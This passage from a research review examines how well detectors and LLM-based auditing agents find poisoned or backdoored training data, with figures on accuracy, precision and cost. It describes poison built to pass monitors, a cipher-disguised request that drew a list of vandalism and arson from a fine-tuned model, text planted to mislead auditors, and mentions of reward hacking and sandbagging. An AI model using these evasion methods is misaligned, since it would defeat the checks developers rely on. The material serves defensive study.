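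Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Inkling, an open-weight model, on fine-tuning runs with known outcomes, which raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it instead on its own successful chains of reasoning gave 0.542, no better than before fine-tuning. So training can improve a model's judgement of a dataset, but the trained model is no longer a zero-shot auditor, and it still did worse than their system with the fitted formula.

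### Misses on difficult data

Experiments on deliberately difficult data are consistent with this. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences that judge samples one by one can't reliably prevent misuse of fine-tuning when the samples are individually harmless. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, the attack-informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of adversarially selected poison. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in an automated stress test that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

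These results come from data selected or optimised to be hard to detect. They indicate fairly well how auditors would perform against a determined attacker, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary poison auditors would miss. They also don't show how many misses were unavoidable, because the samples may have contained evidence that the auditor failed to use.

Auditing is also difficult because a sample's effect can depend on what else is in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can plant a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. Developers should therefore audit the final mixture, and audit it again after adding more data, even clean data.

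### Wrong answers about images

An auditor can misread evidence even when it is visible. Zhu and colleagues warn that both the vision-language model and the language model in VDC sometimes give incorrect replies, so they use voting to limit the effect of these errors.

Voting works well against isolated mistakes. VDC removes a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image only if at least four of the six answers are wrong. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, this would happen to about 0.009% of clean images. The measured rate was 2.75%, roughly 300 times as high. The model would have to get about 23% of its answers wrong to reach that rate with independent mistakes.

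The mistakes more likely come in clusters. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a model that mistakes a blurred ship for a truck will get most of the questions about that picture wrong. Some of the flagged images may also be mislabeled. Either way, asking more questions about the same picture would not help much.

VDC can also misread answers to label-specific questions, because a program only searches them for the word "yes" and, if it finds none, for "no". It would count a reply such as "Yes, it has wings, but it is a bird" in favour of the label "airplane".

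Besides voting, Zhu and colleagues tried asking more questions and switching to another vision-language model, but they did not have the two models vote together. Joint voting might work better against clustered mistakes, because two models with different training won't always fail on the same pictures.

### Benign data that look dangerous

Auditing agents' false alarms are more varied. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler and colleagues gave their agent five benign fine-tuning jobs, and it often rated them as risky.

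The clearest mistake was on a dataset that links protein sequences to diseases. The agent gave the job high scores because it misclassified the data as false medical information. The rows come from a public scientific database, but a general-purpose model can't easily check whether a protein is involved in a disease, and a confident medical claim that it can't verify looks much like misinformation.

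Other high scores were partly justified. A model trained on texts in Kashmiri, a language with little material online, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. The agent had instructions to consider whether an answer was specific enough to cause harm. Training on the dataset of insecure code for teaching doesn't make a model generally misaligned, but someone could use the resulting model to get working exploits.

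Training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, weakened the model's safeguards. In one published audit, the auditing agent asked for ways to destroy property, disguising the request with a simple letter-shifting code. The original model decoded the request and refused, but the model trained on Alpaca answered with a list that included vandalism and arson. A high suspicion score for this training job still counted as a false alarm because the training data was ordinary.

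These two kinds of false alarm need different remedies. A specialist model or a reference database might help an agent that misjudges protein data because it lacks knowledge. But when an agent finds a weakness in the Alpaca model, it has done what its prompt asked. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in how they framed the task, since a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model.

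The risk scale also contributes to these errors. A score of 5 or 6 means "some concerning responses in specific contexts", which describes almost any model after persistent questioning. To reduce false alarms, the researchers tested a high cut-off of 9, but this also lets through real attacks that the agent rated 6 or 8. Asking for two scores would separate how dangerous the model is from how likely it is that somebody tampered with the data.

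### Fixation and differences between runs

A single agent can fixate on a few examples, and scores for the same model vary from one audit to the next. To address this, Egler and colleagues ran ten audits and had another agent review them, which greatly improved detection. They had also considered that combining audits might amplify poor reasoning, and whether this happens depends on the type of error.

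If a benign job gets a dangerously high score in 10% of audits by chance, a majority of nine independent audits would reach the wrong verdict less than 0.1% of the time. But if the agent misunderstands the data in a way that produces a high score in 60% of audits, the majority would be wrong 73% of the time. Repeating audits reduces errors due to chance but amplifies a misunderstanding that affects most audits, so it probably helps more with an ordinary dataset containing a few strange rows than with the protein data.

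The way audit results are combined also affects whether poison is missed. In the earlier example of ten poisoned rows in 1,000, one audit of 20 random rows had about an 18% chance of including any poison, but at least one of ten such audits would include some about 87% of the time. Taking the median of the ten scores would nearly always waste this advantage, because at least six audits would have to include poison to raise the median clearly, and the chance of that is under 1%. A final agent that reads all ten reports can follow up on a finding even if it appears in only one of them. The median is a simple protection against false alarms, but a developer needs the final agent's review to catch rare poison.

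Averaging is more suitable when every run uses the same material, as when Chen and colleagues averaged repeated ratings for each dataset report.

Professional investigations can also miss cases because their coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests. The first search, which relied on an agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

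Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs such as web addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. This found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Although these transcripts were not training data, the method would work well there too, because the first check takes little compute and can run on every row, so coverage doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to read. Its weakness is that the larger model never reviews what the first check fails to select. Finding four incidents that the investigators already knew about is also a fairly easy test of the method.

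### Refusals and the choice of auditor

A model can't judge harmful data if it refuses to read them. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with ciphers or material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Switching to the less restricted model solved the problem for them, but it meant using a less capable auditor.

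A company that audits jobs automatically would also have to decide how to handle refusals by the auditor. Treating them as warnings will cause false alarms on harmless chemistry or biology datasets, while ignoring them may leave the most dangerous datasets unaudited. Passing refused jobs to a second model or a person seems safest. Any evaluation should report the refusal rate alongside the TPR and FPR.

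The researchers compared three auditor models that could read the data and query both versions of the fine-tuned model. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of the attacks and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. The difference is about six of the 160 attack audits and could easily be due to chance.

The models' behavior differed more clearly than their detection rates. Sonnet 4 was better at copying patterns from the training data into its own tests, so it gave attacks high scores, but it also raised the most false alarms. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, correctly gave benign jobs low scores but couldn't get the attacked models to misbehave, so it gave many attacks low scores too. o3 fell between them. A cut-off chosen for one model therefore can't be assumed to suit another, and a company that upgrades its auditor should measure the false positive rate again.

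Models don't seem to be able to audit their own training data before they train on it. Chen and colleagues had models predict how training on a dataset would change them, and the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have failed more because they forecast poorly in general than because they can't judge themselves.

### How reliable LLM judges are on related tasks

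Language-model auditors are also useful but often wrong when they look for sabotaged code, which, like clean-label poison, can look like competent work. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of April 2026*, a digest of new research, the best language-model auditor had an AUROC of 0.77 at detecting sabotage in the code of 11 AI safety research projects. People working with a language model scored slightly lower, so human reviewers apparently could not make up for the models' weaknesses.

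An auditor with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a second-hand account of a study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring of its task. The auditing also produced about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the flags were correct. Detection of sandbagging was lower, at 71% to 81%, and all of those cases were synthetic. Agent logs differ from training data, and the ratio of false alarms to real catches would change with the share of bad cases. The figures are therefore at best a reason not to judge an auditor by its detection rate alone.

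The numbers a language model attaches to its verdicts also need checking. When Chen and colleagues compared forecast probabilities with how often the failures emerged, the frontier models were off by 11 to 12 percentage points on average, against 5 for the system that passed its ratings through a fitted formula. Fitting such a formula works well but requires past cases with known outcomes. Without them, a developer should use risk scores to rank datasets, not as the probability that a dataset is poisoned.

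### Text that addresses the auditor

A language-model auditor reads the suspect data as input, so text in the dataset can influence it directly. Egler and colleagues expect that attackers may include statements that the data are harmless, or material meant to distract the agent. Their own attempts at distraction failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. A few failed attempts by the agent's developers are weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

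How much harm misleading text in a sample can do depends on the audit method. An LLM judge that sees one sample at a time can be misled only about that sample, whereas an agent keeps what it has read in its context, where it can affect later judgments. An agent that reviews other agents' reports could even pick up a misleading statement from a sample it never read. Methods that count words or compare image vectors don't follow instructions, so instructions in a sample can't direct them.

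Ordinary training data seldom contains text addressed to an auditor, so a simple search for such text could give a useful warning, although it would also flag harmless material about AI safety. A developer could also have one model extract findings in a fixed format and pass only those findings to a second model, which makes the decision. Egler and colleagues did not test either defence. Until somebody does, developers should check a favourable verdict from an agent that has read untrusted data against at least one method that doesn't follow instructions.

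## Is the accuracy good enough for real datasets?

In most tests so far, poison made up between 1% and 10% of the data. Real datasets may contain far less, or none at all, and then even an accurate auditor will flag mostly clean samples. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags.

### From accuracy to precision

If π is the poisoned share of a dataset, an auditor's precision follows from its TPR and FPR:

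precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The table applies this to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, using the average rates Zhu and colleagues measured for VDC at the higher poisoning rate (a TPR of 99.91% and an FPR of 2.75%).

| Poisoned share | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4,500 | 4,496 | 1,251 | 78% |
| 0.9% | 450 | 450 | 1,363 | 25% |
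| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1,375 | 0.4% |

VDC finds practically all the poison in every row, but the number of false alarms hardly changes while the number of poisoned images collapses.

The calculation assumes that TPR and FPR stay fixed as poison gets rarer. VDC's rates held when 0.9% of the data was poisoned, so extending them to 0.01% is reasonable, but the assumption would be wrong for many other detectors. In the same experiments, SPECTRE's FPR fell from 22.29% to 5.91% when the poison became ten times rarer, and its TPR rose from 77.20% to 98.11%.

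When a detector flags a sample, the odds that the sample is poisoned rise by a factor of TPR/FPR, which is about 36 for VDC. Half of VDC's flags are therefore correct when about one sample in 37 is poisoned. Well below that share, halving the FPR would nearly double precision, while raising the TPR from 99.91% to 100% would barely change it.

### How little poison an attack needs

Very low poisoning rates matter because some attacks succeed at them. In 2025, Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor models of every size they tested. If that number also holds for much larger models, the share of poisoned documents an attack needs will keep shrinking as datasets grow.

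In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million captioned web images. Poisoning about 230 of them (0.01%) gave one model a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%.

Suppose 250 of ten million documents are poisoned, and an auditor catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one flag in 400 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.0025%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 120,000 clean documents without a false alarm. None of the tests of language-model judges described so far comes close to that.

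### Deleting samples and reviewing them

Even when only one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned, a developer who deletes every flagged document loses only 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues deleted much more, removing the 10% of image–text pairs that an outlier detector ranked as most suspicious, then trained new models on the rest. In the attack with 230 poisoned pairs, at most one deleted pair in a thousand was poisoned, yet the ASR fell from 100% to 0.0%. Across nine attacks, average accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 16.6% to 16.4%. The ASR fell below 1% in seven of the nine, and to 9.6% and 15.0% in the other two.

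Deletion harms the model when the false positive rate is high enough. On CIFAR-10, the spectral-signature method discarded 49% of the clean images, and accuracy fell from 93.02% to 86.78%. A small average loss in accuracy can also hide a larger loss for a particular group, because false positives are not random. If an auditor repeatedly flags clean samples from one language or one kind of medical image, deletion could remove most of those samples.

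When a filter deletes the samples it flags, the amount of poison left matters more. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a filter that removed more than 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker who expected the filter could add more documents, but would need 2.5 times as many at a TPR of 60% and 100 times as many at a TPR of 99%.

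At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 flags by hand to find 250 poisoned documents would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Precision matters just as much if a flag has consequences for whoever supplied the data. Gao, Peng and colleagues warn in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) that false alarms could lead a data company to treat honest contributors as malicious.

Review is more practical when each flag covers a whole fine-tuning job. With all its tools, the agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* caught 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If 10 of a company's 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would flag about six of them along with about 100 benign jobs. Only about 5% of the flags would be correct, but a small team could investigate 106 jobs, and the four missed attacks would be a bigger problem than the false alarms.

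### The cost of reading everything

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for VDC's running time. If K is the number of classes, N the number of images, and N_g and N_s the numbers of general and label-specific questions, the time grows as

T·K·N_s + T′·(N_g + N_s)·N + T·N_g·N,

where T is the time for one call to the language model and T′ the time for one call to the vision-language model. The terms cover writing the questions, answering them and checking the free descriptions. For CIFAR-10, with two general and four label-specific questions, they come to 40, 300,000 and 100,000 calls, or eight calls per image. If a call cost a hundredth of a cent, the audit would cost $40; at a tenth of a cent, it would cost $400. Either is affordable for most developers.

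VDC can reuse its questions for every image with the same label, but nearly every web image has its own caption, so K is almost as large as N. Writing new questions for each caption takes at least one more call per image, which would bring an audit of 2.3 million pairs to about 21 million calls. At a tenth of a second each, that is about 575 hours of computation.

An LLM judge needs only one call per sample, so its cost depends on the length of the text. Ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each contain 10 billion tokens. Reading them would cost $1,000 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, or $10,000 at $1 per million. Reviewing 100,000 false alarms for one minute each at $30 an hour would cost about $50,000. For a dataset of this size, reviewing false alarms is therefore likely to cost more than running the model.

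The tradeoff is different for pretraining datasets with trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, for models of the same size. Auditing all the data with a model as large as the one being trained would add roughly a third to the training computation, while a model a tenth of the size would add about 3%.

Auditing agents keep costs down by reading very little. An audit by the fine-tuning agent cost $1 for about 24 turns, or roughly four cents per turn. At that rate, reading all 12,000 rows of the insecure-code dataset, one per turn, would cost about $500, several times the $120 average cost of fine-tuning. The actual cost would probably be higher because the agent's transcript grows with every turn.

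### A cheap first pass

Developers can reduce both costs by screening every sample with a cheap detector and using a stronger auditor only on the samples it flags. Suppose the cheap detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, while the stronger auditor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% and costs 100 times as much per sample. The table shows the results for the ten million documents, 250 of which are poisoned.

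| Screening | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | 238 | 99,998 | 0.24% | 1 |
| Strong auditor alone | 225 | 99,998 | 0.22% | 100 |
| Both, with independent errors | 214 | 1,000 | 18% | 2 |
| Both, with 30% of false alarms repeated | 214 | 29,999 | 0.7% | 2 |

If the two auditors' errors are independent, together they are about 80 times as precise as the strong auditor alone, for a fiftieth of the price. But the last row is probably more realistic for two language models. A clean document that the first auditor flags tends to be strange or unpleasant, and the second is likely to flag it for the same reason. A developer therefore has to measure the second auditor's FPR on clean samples that the first one flagged, because measuring it on random clean samples would give a figure that is much too low.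 Pairing detectors that use different evidence, such as a word count and a language model, should also help.

The second stage can't catch poisoned samples that the first one misses. Zhu and colleagues tried the simplest low-compute check for images, which flags a picture if its CLIP similarity to the label is below 0.2. On CIFAR-10, it flagged just 1.98% of the clean images but caught only 28% to 52% of the poisoned ones, depending on the attack. Using it as a first pass for VDC would lose most of VDC's advantage. A first pass needs a looser threshold than a detector that works alone, even if that means sending several times as many samples to the second stage.

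There is little direct evidence on staged audits of training data. The ten-audit method for fine-tuning jobs ran all ten audits on every job, so it tested repeated audits rather than staged ones.

### What ordinary curation removes

Web text usually goes through filters that need little compute before anyone trains on it. A typical pipeline extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes poison. They reproduced the pipelines behind three text datasets (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and one code dataset (StarCoder2), and ran three published sets of poisoned samples through them along with the clean originals.

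| Poisoned data | Samples or pairs | Change in survival compared with clean originals |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a trigger word | 445 | none |
| Code-completion examples | 180 | −3.3 to 0.0 points |
| Preference data that plant a jailbreak | 2,000 | −5.9 to +6.4 points |

The survival rates of poisoned and clean data never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in that case more of the poisoned data survived. A perplexity filter removed 3.4 points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones, but the published pipelines do not use one. These pipelines were not designed to detect poisoning. Given these results, a developer can't assume that a well-curated dataset is any safer from poisoning than raw text.

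Zhang and colleagues also examined the output of Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors, in order to make models worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor. The code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. In a hand-checked sample, 66.5% of the code documents had defects before filtering and 65.2% of those that remained had defects afterwards, so the filter barely distinguished defective code from sound code.

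Adding a language model that reads for meaning as a second stage would be a doubtful remedy for this material. Zhang and colleagues gave six such models the same written criteria as the human annotators. The annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but even the best model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.57, and the worst model's was 0.16.

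The study also suggests that such documents are rare. It found 14 distinct documents from the Poison Fountain feed in six monthly crawls by the public archive Common Crawl, from January to June 2026. Other copies may exist elsewhere, but with so few in the archive, almost every flag from an auditor reading a whole crawl would be a false alarm.

### Detectors that learn from the suspect data

Some detectors without a language model have much lower false positive rates. Gao and colleagues' Telltale trains an ordinary network on the suspect data and records each sample's loss, a measure of the network's error, after every pass. Once training has settled, the losses of poisoned and clean samples tend to fluctuate differently. Telltale keeps only this later part of each loss curve, compresses it, and uses a Fourier transform to break its fluctuations down by frequency. A clustering algorithm that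 doesn't require the number of groups in advance then separates the poisoned samples.

The paper's summary reports a TPR of at least 95.52% and an FPR of at most 0.61%. A few results fall outside those limits but are still good, including a TPR of 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and an FPR of 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10. Telltale also works on text. On film reviews with a misspelled word as the trigger, it caught 99.42% of the poisoned samples with an FPR of 0.17%.

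With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a visible patch, Telltale had a TPR of 99.90% and an FPR of 0.17%, which gives a precision of about 86%. VDC's rates would give a precision of 27% at the same poisoning rate. Telltale's advantage is smaller on a dataset without poison, where it would flag about 620 of the 50,000 images and VDC would flag about 1,375. Telltale's FPR was seven times as high on clean data as on this poisoned dataset, so the assumption of fixed rates fails here too.

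Telltale can also find clean-label poison, which a label check can't. In one test, 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, all with correct labels. Telltale caught 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean images, a precision of 7%. A person could look through the 329 flagged images in an afternoon, but might not be able to see the trigger.

The method needs no verified clean data, but it needs a network trained for many passes over the suspect data, typically 120 in the CIFAR-10 tests. This takes little compute for small images. The method can't be used in the same form for a language model that trains on most of its pretraining text only once, because a single loss value has no fluctuations to analyse.

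Huang and colleagues' outlier detection is designed for large sets of captioned images. It first trains CLIP on the suspect data, then takes a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compares each image's vector with the others. One version, the simplified local outlier factor, gives image q the score

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ d(q)/d(o),

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o of q, and d is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues used k = 16. If the 16th neighbour of q is 10 units away, while those of its neighbours are each 5 units away, the score is 2. A score well above 1 means that q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

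Poisoned images share a trigger, so CLIP groups them away from ordinary images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so any poisoned image stands out because it has no poisoned neighbours. The method therefore works better when poison is rare, unlike an auditor that needs several examples of the same trigger. It becomes less reliable when a batch contains many poisoned images, although this score remained fairly stable up to a poisoning rate of 5%.

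The AUROC ranged from 0.971 to 0.9996 across ten attacks with one type of image encoder, and from 0.715 to 0.985 with another. Detection took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs for CC3M, which nominally has three million image-caption pairs, although expired links left only 2.3 million. That time doesn't include training CLIP on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours. A developer would then have to train again on the cleaned data.

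A ranking also reduces the work of review, because a person can start with the most suspicious samples and stop when they are no longer interesting. When Huang and colleagues did this with the original CC3M, which nobody was known to have poisoned, they found many placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available. They also found 798 similar pictures with an identical caption about a birthday cake. A pattern reconstructed from these pictures made a publicly released CLIP model match 98.92% of ImageNet test images to that caption. No attacker was needed to create this backdoor, and an audit that counted those pictures as clean would have treated detecting them as a false alarm.
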